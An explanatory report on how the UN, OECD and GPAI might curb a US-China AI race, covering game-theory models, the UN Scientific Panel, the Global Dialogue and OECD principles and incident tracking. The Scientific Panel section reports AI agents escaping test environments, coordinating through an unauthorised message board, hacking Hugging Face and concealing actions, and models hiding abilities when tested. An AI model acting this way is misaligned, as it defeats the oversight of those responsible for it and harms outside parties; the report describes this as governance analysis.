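# International bodies and the AI race: what the United Nations, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI can do

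## The international bodies and the race they might prevent

International AI governance consists of the institutions, agreements and standards through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Three organisations do much of this work: the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). One problem they face is the AI race, a competition to build more capable AI in which each side takes less time or care over safety because it fears falling behind. Concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and on the United States and China, where companies build most of those systems. Whether the three bodies could prevent such a race depends partly on their membership and powers, and partly on what the competitors want.

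### The three bodies

The UN has 193 member states, including the United States and China. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost any subject and make recommendations on it. Members negotiate most resolutions informally and adopt them by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. The Assembly has used these powers to set up a Scientific Panel of experts on AI and a recurring Global Dialogue on the subject. It cannot pass legally binding resolutions or enforce its recommendations, according to a paper on atrocity prevention by the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. The fifteen-member Security Council can make binding decisions, which all UN members must carry out under Article 25 of the UN Charter. *Binding or Not?* (2024), a legal study of those decisions, lists the Council's five permanent members: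 Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Any of the five can block a decision by voting against it. In principle, the Council could therefore order limits on AI that threatened international peace, but it could not impose them on the United States or China against their will.

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and writes common standards. The United States is a member, but China is not. Its governing Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member except those that abstain, or Recommendations, which the OECD describes as political commitments without legal force. The Council adopted the OECD AI Principles as a Recommendation. Even a Decision carries no sanctions. *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a brief by the think tank Instituto Talanoa on how well OECD instruments work, attributes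 any influence they have to peer pressure and published comparisons of performance.

GPAI, which joined with the OECD's AI work in 2024, has 46 member countries plus the European Union. The countries are the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The United States is again a member and China is not. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, have experts to nominate and pay €20,000 a year. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it also needs the consent of every existing member, so any one of them could keep China out. GPAI's main working body, the Plenary, meets twice a year to discuss AI governance, endorse policy papers and approve a work programme, none of which creates legal duties.

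### Soft law, treaties and verification

Most of what these bodies have produced on AI is soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and pledges that states or companies adopt but have no legal obligation to follow. A binding treaty does create legal obligations, but only for the states that ratify it, and it usually affects companies only once their own government has passed laws to implement it.

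A treaty can be binding without providing for verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Soft law can include some checking, as when OECD members compare one another's performance against a non-binding standard. Supporters of a "binding AI treaty" therefore may or may not also want inspectors.

### Three competitions with one name

People use "AI arms race" for at least three different things. One is competition between companies for customers, investors, staff and the lead in research. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. Another is competition between states to have the most capable systems within their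 borders, which governments pursue with subsidies, investment restrictions and export controls (national rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology to other countries).

A treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed completely without changing the contest over frontier AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with a rival over drones that can find and kill targets without human confirmation. Neither state in that scenario needs to be near the frontier of AI research.

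Competition between companies and competition between states overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, distinguishes races between companies alone, races between companies with state backing, and races between states. In the exercises, companies tended to race without state backing when governments gave them wide freedom and ignored the risks. The remedy depends on the kind of race, because a government can pass a law to restrain its own companies, but two rival states have no legislature above them.

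### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has two simple models of a race between states. In both, two states each choose to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how each state ranks the outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's ranking first.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
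|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so it races. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles of this kind in 1950 at RAND, which was interested in game theory because it might apply to nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

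A promise between the two states to hold back does not change their payoffs. State A can still expect 4 from racing instead of 3 if it trusts B to keep the promise, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't, so A does better by breaking its own promise whether or not it trusts B.

In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each state's top two outcomes change places:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
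|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 rather than 1). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A promise can work here because a state that believes the other's promise has no reason to cheat.

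How sure A must be that B will hold back depends on the payoffs. If we treat the numbers as amounts and let q be the probability A assigns to B holding back, then holding back gives A an average of 4q + 1(1 − q), and racing gives it 3q + 2(1 − q). Holding back is better when q is above one half. But if being the only one to hold back were a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. A state that secretly means to race is also better off when its rival holds back (3 against 2), so it would make the same promise as an honest one. Verification is therefore useful even between states that both sincerely prefer restraint.

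### Which game the AI race resembles

Abraham and colleagues give a condition that separates the two cases. Their model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, at which it gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents accidents, misuse, war or loss of control.

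A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it bears the shared loss c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if c is larger (Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game"). If, for illustration, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and in an assurance game if c is 30.

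A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the same idea in terms of probability. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if it does not, and p the chance of that loss. If mutual restraint is worth zero, breaking it is worthwhile only when p is below W/(W + D). For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of defeat cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does, however, raise how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before it does the same.

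Both models treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state lead in developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work). They find the temptation to race strongest when the states are nearly level. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard races anyway because it sees a small chance to overtake. Reassurance would not help in that case, because the laggard is not racing out of mistrust. They also find that if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. This cannot happen in the RAND model, where one country accelerating is enough to bring the full harm on both.

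Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", since the assumptions that make it worth winning also make it extremely dangerous. That conclusion seems premature, because nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the race is a trust dilemma, and the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues attach to racing is their own reading of expert surveys. In any case, governments act on the danger they perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one player has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and the other knows it, both still defect, so it is not enough for Washington or Beijing alone to fear losing control.

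### What an international body can supply

Shared information can change these perceptions. If both governments accept the same evidence that racing is very dangerous, and each knows that the other accepts it, a prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game. Evidence that the danger is small would tend to have the opposite effect. The kind of information also matters. Roussel and colleagues note that in an early model by Armstrong and others, knowing too much about a rival's progress made catastrophe more likely.

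Common rules define what counts as "holding back", which might mean staying under a limit on compute (the computing power used to train or run an AI system) or passing a set of tests before release. Without a shared definition, two states could each believe that they had kept their word and that the other had not.

Checking with consequences is the only one of these that changes the prisoner's dilemma directly. If we again treat the numbers in the first table as amounts, we can subtract 2 from the payoff of any state caught racing. If detection is certain, racing against a restrained rival yields 2 instead of 4, and racing against another racer yields 0 instead of 2, so holding back is better in both cases. If inspectors catch only some violations, the expected penalty shrinks in proportion, and at a detection rate below one half, racing is again the better choice. A heavier penalty can make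 up for weaker detection, up to a point, but no penalty works if violations are never detected.

When no court can enforce an agreement between states not to race, they usually punish a state that cheats by racing again themselves. According to Abraham and colleagues, the threat of this can sustain an agreement if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given period and if, until it does, states do better by holding back than by all racing. If AGI might arrive very soon, the state that cheats may win before the others can punish it.

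The UN, the OECD and GPAI already supply information and non-binding rules. None of them can currently check what the United States and China do at the frontier of AI and penalize either country for breaking a limit.

### Five views and five questions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some want the United Nations to lead, because it is the only one of the three bodies that includes China. Others want a smaller group of states to set the standards through the OECD and GPAI, and expect more countries to follow. Advocates of a binding agreement with inspections think nothing weaker would stop a race. Those who put national advantage first think it is safer to stay ahead than to rely on global rules that a rival might break. Some critics deny that there is a single race, and argue that talk of one does harm by giving governments a reason to delay regulation.

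Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Would rivals really cut safety in order to win?
- Do voluntary commitments change what companies and governments do?
- Could anyone check whether a state was complying with limits on AI?
- How far does the record of earlier arms control carry over to AI?
- Will the United States and China, after their summits of 2026, agree on limits?

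## The view that the United Nations should lead

The UN is the only one of the three bodies that China belongs to, and the only one that gives a country with no AI industry the same vote as the United States. People who want the UN to lead think that containing an AI race requires both China's membership and equal votes. The best-known advocate of this view is António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General since 2017. China and many developing countries agree with him, although they want different things from the UN.

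### The case for a universal body

Harm from AI crosses borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human supervision, had got into a government database of health statistics. The American company OpenAI had built the agent, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can regulate AI at home, but it has little influence over how a company in San Francisco trains and tests its systems, and most governments have even less.

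Guterres wants countries to adopt common standards. In Geneva in July 2026, he argued that if countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the ...". If each writes its own rules, he said, the patchwork raises costs and "protects no one", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. In September he told the competitors that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

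Supporters also want every government to have the same evidence. The journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI, told ministers in Geneva that most of their countries could not yet test or audit advanced systems. They have to rely on what companies publish and what richer governments tell them. Washington and Beijing may each suspect the other of exaggerating the dangers of AI to slow its rival down. Both might find it easier to believe experts whom neither controls.

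For many developing countries, access to AI matters at least as much as safety. They fear that a few countries will own the technology and the rest will have to pay to use it. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation that represents developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

### From ethical principles to a panel and a forum

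UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, acted first. In November 2021 its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which asks governments, among other things, not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. UNESCO's Director-General said in Geneva that the agency now helps more than 80 countries apply it, but he acknowledged "a significant gap" between ambition and implementation. The Recommendation came out a year before ChatGPT, and it deals much more with how people use AI than with how fast companies develop it.

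Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a network for building skills. It decided against recommending an international AI agency yet, but said states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

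The same month, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging statement of intentions, and its annex on technology, the Global Digital Compact. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, these texts gave the UN its mandate for the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and more say in who sat on it. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they reached consensus on a vague text that left open how the panel would make its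 own rules.

### How the Scientific Panel works

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI after an open call for candidates. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Ressa shares the chair with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The panel summarises existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter thematic briefs on urgent issues. It covers only non-military uses of AI and may not tell governments what to do. UN staff help with logistics, but the UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

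Governments have a much larger part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) than in the AI panel, though people often compare the two. They help choose the IPCC's questions, comment on its drafts and approve the summary that policymakers read. Each cycle of IPCC reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

AI develops too fast for the climate panel's timetable. The preliminary report estimates that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

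However, governments that have approved a summary of the evidence cannot easily disown it later, and each knows that the others have approved it too. The AI panel lacks this advantage because Washington and Beijing can both receive its report without saying whether they agree with it, so neither finds out whether the other accepts it.

The membership is also not fully independent of companies. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Excluding such people would mean losing expertise, because much of the knowledge about frontier systems is inside those firms.

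### What the panel has found

The main warning of the July report is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The panel also says in its *Preliminary Report* that policymakers need good evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) lists other findings. AI already reasons at an expert level in mathematics and science. The panel expects a shift towards agents that carry out real-world tasks, though shortages of energy and good data may slow growth. It sees a risk that people will lose control of AI systems as the systems become more autonomous and deceptive. Existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

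Bengio told delegates in Geneva that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. He said some frontier models could recognise when someone was testing them and hide their abilities. Ressa cited a frontier model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems.

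All 40 members had to agree on the report's contents, which Ressa called "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That should make it harder for a government to dismiss the report as alarmist. It also means the report leaves out some of what individual members believe, which may matter if the decisive question is how likely a catastrophe is.

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered an incident in July. A group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Researchers had long said that loss of control would require three things: an AI with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real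 system, not a laboratory".

The more comfortable explanation of the incident, according to the panel, is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which it could fix. The panel worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, stronger security may not be enough, because agents could learn how the safeguards work and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure in one company can spread to other organisations and countries.

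The brief is more useful than the July report for the argument about racing. It concerns a real event, appeared about two months afterwards, and offers some evidence of the size of the shared harm, on which the choice between racing and restraint depends. One incident cannot settle how large that harm is. OpenAI's agents were also under evaluation when they escaped, so the incident does not by itself prove that competition had led the company to cut corners.

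### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year and is open to all UN members. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and the compatibility of national rules, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

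Guterres set out four priorities. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate them. On human rights, he wanted people, not machines, to make decisions in fields such as justice and policing. He announced that he would propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries, and he asked AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems. He also launched a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access.

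The Dialogue did not negotiate an agreement. Its formal product was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which appeared on 8 September. They saw views converging in four areas, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment.
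- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these concerns the pace of frontier development, and a government could accept all four while racing as hard as it can.

The participants did not fully agree even on this modest list. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reviewed the national statements and found no mention of human rights in the one by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay put human rights at the centre. The statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. The participants did share an interest in universal access to AI.

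The United States kept its distance, sending one Commerce Department official of assistant-secretary rank, according to 留白 (2026), in *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the Christian Science Monitor. A White House official did speak at another meeting in Geneva the next day. In the same article, Linda Bonyo, founder of a Kenyan legal organisation, says she used to hold international online meetings in the afternoon so that Americans could attend, but now holds them in the morning to suit China.

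The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It will matter more than the first. The new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They will have to do most of that work in the months before the meeting.

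### Bridgetown and the one-year call

Political attention grew quickly over the autumn. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He asked UN members to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight.

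According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres said the framework would need to include a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He did not say who would oversee it, or whether a government or company could refuse oversight.

The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The leaders of Finland and Norway had already made a similar call, and a Finnish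 minister said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will oversee work on the framework for almost all of the year Guterres has asked for. The successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because it rests on a General Assembly resolution, but could give it less attention, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) raises as a real risk.

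### China's proposals and its own organisation

China has been the most consistent supporter of a UN role among the major powers. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity. In Geneva, China's ambassador Jia Guide called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He also said countries had a right to choose their own AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026). He was presumably referring to American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

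China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. In July 2026, the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand came to Shanghai for China's annual AI conference. ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) describes the event as a bid to fill a gap that the United States had left. By August 2026, Chatham House was listing WAICO alongside the US-led grouping Pax Silica as something the UN's effort could not compete with.

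Supporters of the UN can take some encouragement from China's position, because it means that one of the two main competitors accepts the forum. But China has given up very little by supporting the UN so far. Nothing on the UN's agenda would require China to slow down a laboratory or admit an inspector, and most of what the UN is seeking, such as capacity building and freedom to choose suppliers, would also help Chinese companies sell abroad. It is not yet known how China would respond to a rule that did constrain it.

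### How this machinery could slow a race

If the Scientific Panel finds strong evidence that racing is very dangerous, and the American and Chinese governments both accept it, each may come to prefer mutual restraint to winning. They can then state their views publicly at the Dialogue, so that each learns what the other believes.

They would still need to know what restraint consists of. Common tests, definitions and rules for reporting incidents could define it. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a modest start: countries would agree by 2027 on shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident-reporting systems. Chatham House considers this feasible even as tension between the great powers rises, because the measures are technical.

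Countries that buy frontier AI could add some commercial pressure. If a hundred governments required the same safety tests, a company that skipped them to save time would lose access to their markets. Guterres came close to this idea when he said that systems with global reach "must meet standards worthy of global trust". The framework he wants within a year could also introduce independent oversight, and with it some ability to check who is following the rules.

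Events in 2026 give this chain only limited support. Two days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The brief had evidently not persuaded his government that the danger called for global rules. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, but it was bilateral, and there is no evidence that the panel's work led to it.

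Countries that buy AI systems also have less leverage than they appear to. Many depend on American or Chinese systems that they cannot replace. A government that insists on strict tests may get new models later than its neighbours, so each has a reason to let others insist instead. The UN is trying to solve the same problem on a larger scale between the great powers.

### Objections and replies

The most serious weakness is that the UN cannot inspect an AI laboratory or punish a government that breaks its commitments, so it has no direct way to make racing less attractive. The panel cannot make companies hand over data and relies mainly on research published by others.

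Supporters reply that institutions often begin by assessing evidence and gain powers later. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments signed the UN climate convention. That precedent is encouraging about agreements but much less so about results, because global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. The process also took time that governments may not have if AI keeps developing at the pace the panel describes.

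Oweke's complaint about vague rules concerns the panel's credibility. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, drafting reports and making decisions. Resolution 79/325 did not specify how the AI panel would settle such matters, so a government that dislikes a finding could attack the procedure behind it. So far the vague rules seem to have helped more than they have hurt, since the panel produced a full report within four months of its first meeting and a brief within about two months of the breach, but they will be tested when a finding threatens a powerful member's interests.

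Competition between UN agencies wastes money and attention. Donor contributions are shrinking, and according to Oweke, agencies fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN entities were running 623 initiatives to build AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The official said only 87 of these, about one in seven, involved more than one entity. On the day the Scientific Panel released its first report, the UN's telecommunications agency joined political and business leaders in announcing a separate AI commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. The UN's shared online catalogue of its AI work may reduce duplication, but it does not establish which agency leads.

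The Security Council could in theory make limits on AI binding and enforce them. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, at France's invitation, and the United States and China took opposite positions. Either can veto a binding decision. A country that broke agreed limits could therefore veto its own punishment, so an agreement between the United States and China could not rely on the Council to enforce it. The veto is less of an obstacle to agreeing on limits in the first place, because if both countries wanted them neither would block them, and if one did not, no treaty could bind it either.

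Getting 193 governments to agree on anything demanding remains difficult. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Including every state gives the UN its legitimacy, but it also tends to limit UN texts to what nobody objects to. The Center on International Cooperation regards this as the central tension of the process. To work around it, Chatham House suggests letting smaller coalitions develop standards on particular problems and using the UN to connect them. Delegates in Geneva called this approach a "Dialogue of Dialogues". It would suit countries outside the rivalry between the great powers, but Chatham House accepts that it could not bind the United States or China.

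## The view that a smaller group of states should set the standards

Chatham House suggests that small coalitions should write standards for others to adopt. People who favour this approach would start with countries that have similar laws and political systems, let them agree on a standard, and then invite everyone else to adopt it. Such coalitions already exist, and the OECD has worked on AI in this way since 2016. Supporters also rely on GPAI and on the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies.

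### Why start with a few countries

A small group of states can agree on standards quickly. The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to convene AI experts, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting standard on 22 May 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). UNESCO's members adopted their own standard two and a half years later. When chatbots and image generators made the OECD's definition of AI look dated, the committee approved a new one on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

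Shared legal traditions help explain the speed. OECD members had already written common standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct, so the AI text could build on them. When GPAI joined the OECD's work, the OECD (2024) described the members as countries that "share similar approaches to AI opportunities and risks".

OECD members host most of the leading AI companies outside China. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are American, Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian. If OECD members agreed on rules for frontier AI and enforced them at home, they could restrain the race between these companies without China's agreement. That is a serious advantage over the UN for anyone who worries mainly about competition between companies.

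Other countries have often followed the OECD's lead. Forty-two governments, six of them from outside the organisation, signed up to the OECD AI Principles on the day of their adoption, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine were among those that joined later. In June 2019, about five weeks after the adoption, the leaders of the G20 endorsed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China belongs to the G20, so it accepted the substance of a text it had no vote on. This committed China to little, because the G20 principles are no more binding than the originals, but it suggests that China will not reject a standard merely because a mostly Western organisation wrote it.

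### What governments sign up to

The OECD AI Principles consist of five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations for governments. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendations are that governments invest in AI research, help provide the data and computing that AI needs, write flexible policies, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

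The principle on safety is the most relevant to the race. Since the 2024 revision, it has included a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Under the principle on accountability, developers should manage risks at every stage of a system's life. However, developers need to provide a way to override a system only "as appropriate", and no outside body has to approve their judgement of what is appropriate.

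Adherence is a political commitment, not a legal one, so any pressure to honour it comes from reporting. Officials in each country tell the OECD about their AI policies, OECD staff compare them, and a committee of governments reports to the Council on how well countries are meeting the commitment.

The first full review, by the OECD (2024), concluded that the 46 adherents were putting the Principles into practice. Forty-one had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the Principles for theirs. So officials read the Principles, but it is harder to tell whether the Principles changed what governments did, because most would probably have written an AI strategy in those years anyway and the review relied heavily on governments' own reports.

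The Recommendation also aims to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". If customers want trustworthy AI and can recognise it, companies will compete to be safe as well as capable. Customers cannot easily recognise it, though, and much of the OECD's practical work is collecting information that might help them. Better information would not solve the whole problem, because even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

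### How the OECD's definition of AI spread

A legal definition of AI determines which products a law covers. The OECD's definition has had more influence than any other part of the Recommendation, because lawmakers have copied it into binding texts. The European Union used the 2023 version, with small changes, in its AI Act of 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it for its convention on AI, a binding treaty. In July 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel used a looser description with some of the same phrases.

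Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, set the versions side by side. The main differences are these:

| Text | Where the system's objectives come from | Autonomy | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | systems "vary in their levels" | adds content |
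| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | "designed to operate" with varying levels | same as OECD, 2023 |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | no mention of objectives | "varying degrees" | adds actions |

Salvaggio objects that people have gradually disappeared from the definition. The 2019 version described people setting the objectives and designing the system, while in the UN version machines "perceive, learn and act", apparently on their own. He thinks this makes it easier to forget that companies decide what to build and release. He also thinks governments that rely on the panel's report will carry the omission into their policies.

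He has a point about the UN panel's wording, but the OECD had a good reason to drop "human-defined". A system that learns from data can pursue an objective that nobody wrote down. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in July 2026 may have been doing that. A company could have argued that a law based on the 2019 wording did not apply to such behaviour, which is the kind that most worries safety researchers. Elsewhere in the Recommendation, the OECD makes the people and organisations behind a system accountable for it.

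The spread of the definition shows that a non-binding text can become law within five years if a legislature takes it up. But the definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models and sets no threshold of capability or compute, so two governments could agree on it without either knowing what the other meant by holding back on AI development.

### Counting policies, harms and capabilities

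The OECD's oldest tool for putting the Principles into practice is a public database of AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact person in each participating government to fill in a structured survey about new policies, including their budgets and target groups. Users can search the database by country or type of policy. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. It now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), an entry in the database. A government drafting a law can quickly see what others have tried, but it will learn less about what worked, since few countries evaluate their AI strategies.

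A second database tracks harm. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if an AI system contributed to actual harm, and an AI hazard if it plausibly could have. For example, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is an incident, while running a red light without hitting anyone is a hazard. The harms that count are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

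The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the system finds cases:

1. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
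3. The models classify each article about an event separately, and the most common answer wins. If two articles out of three describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from different outlets.
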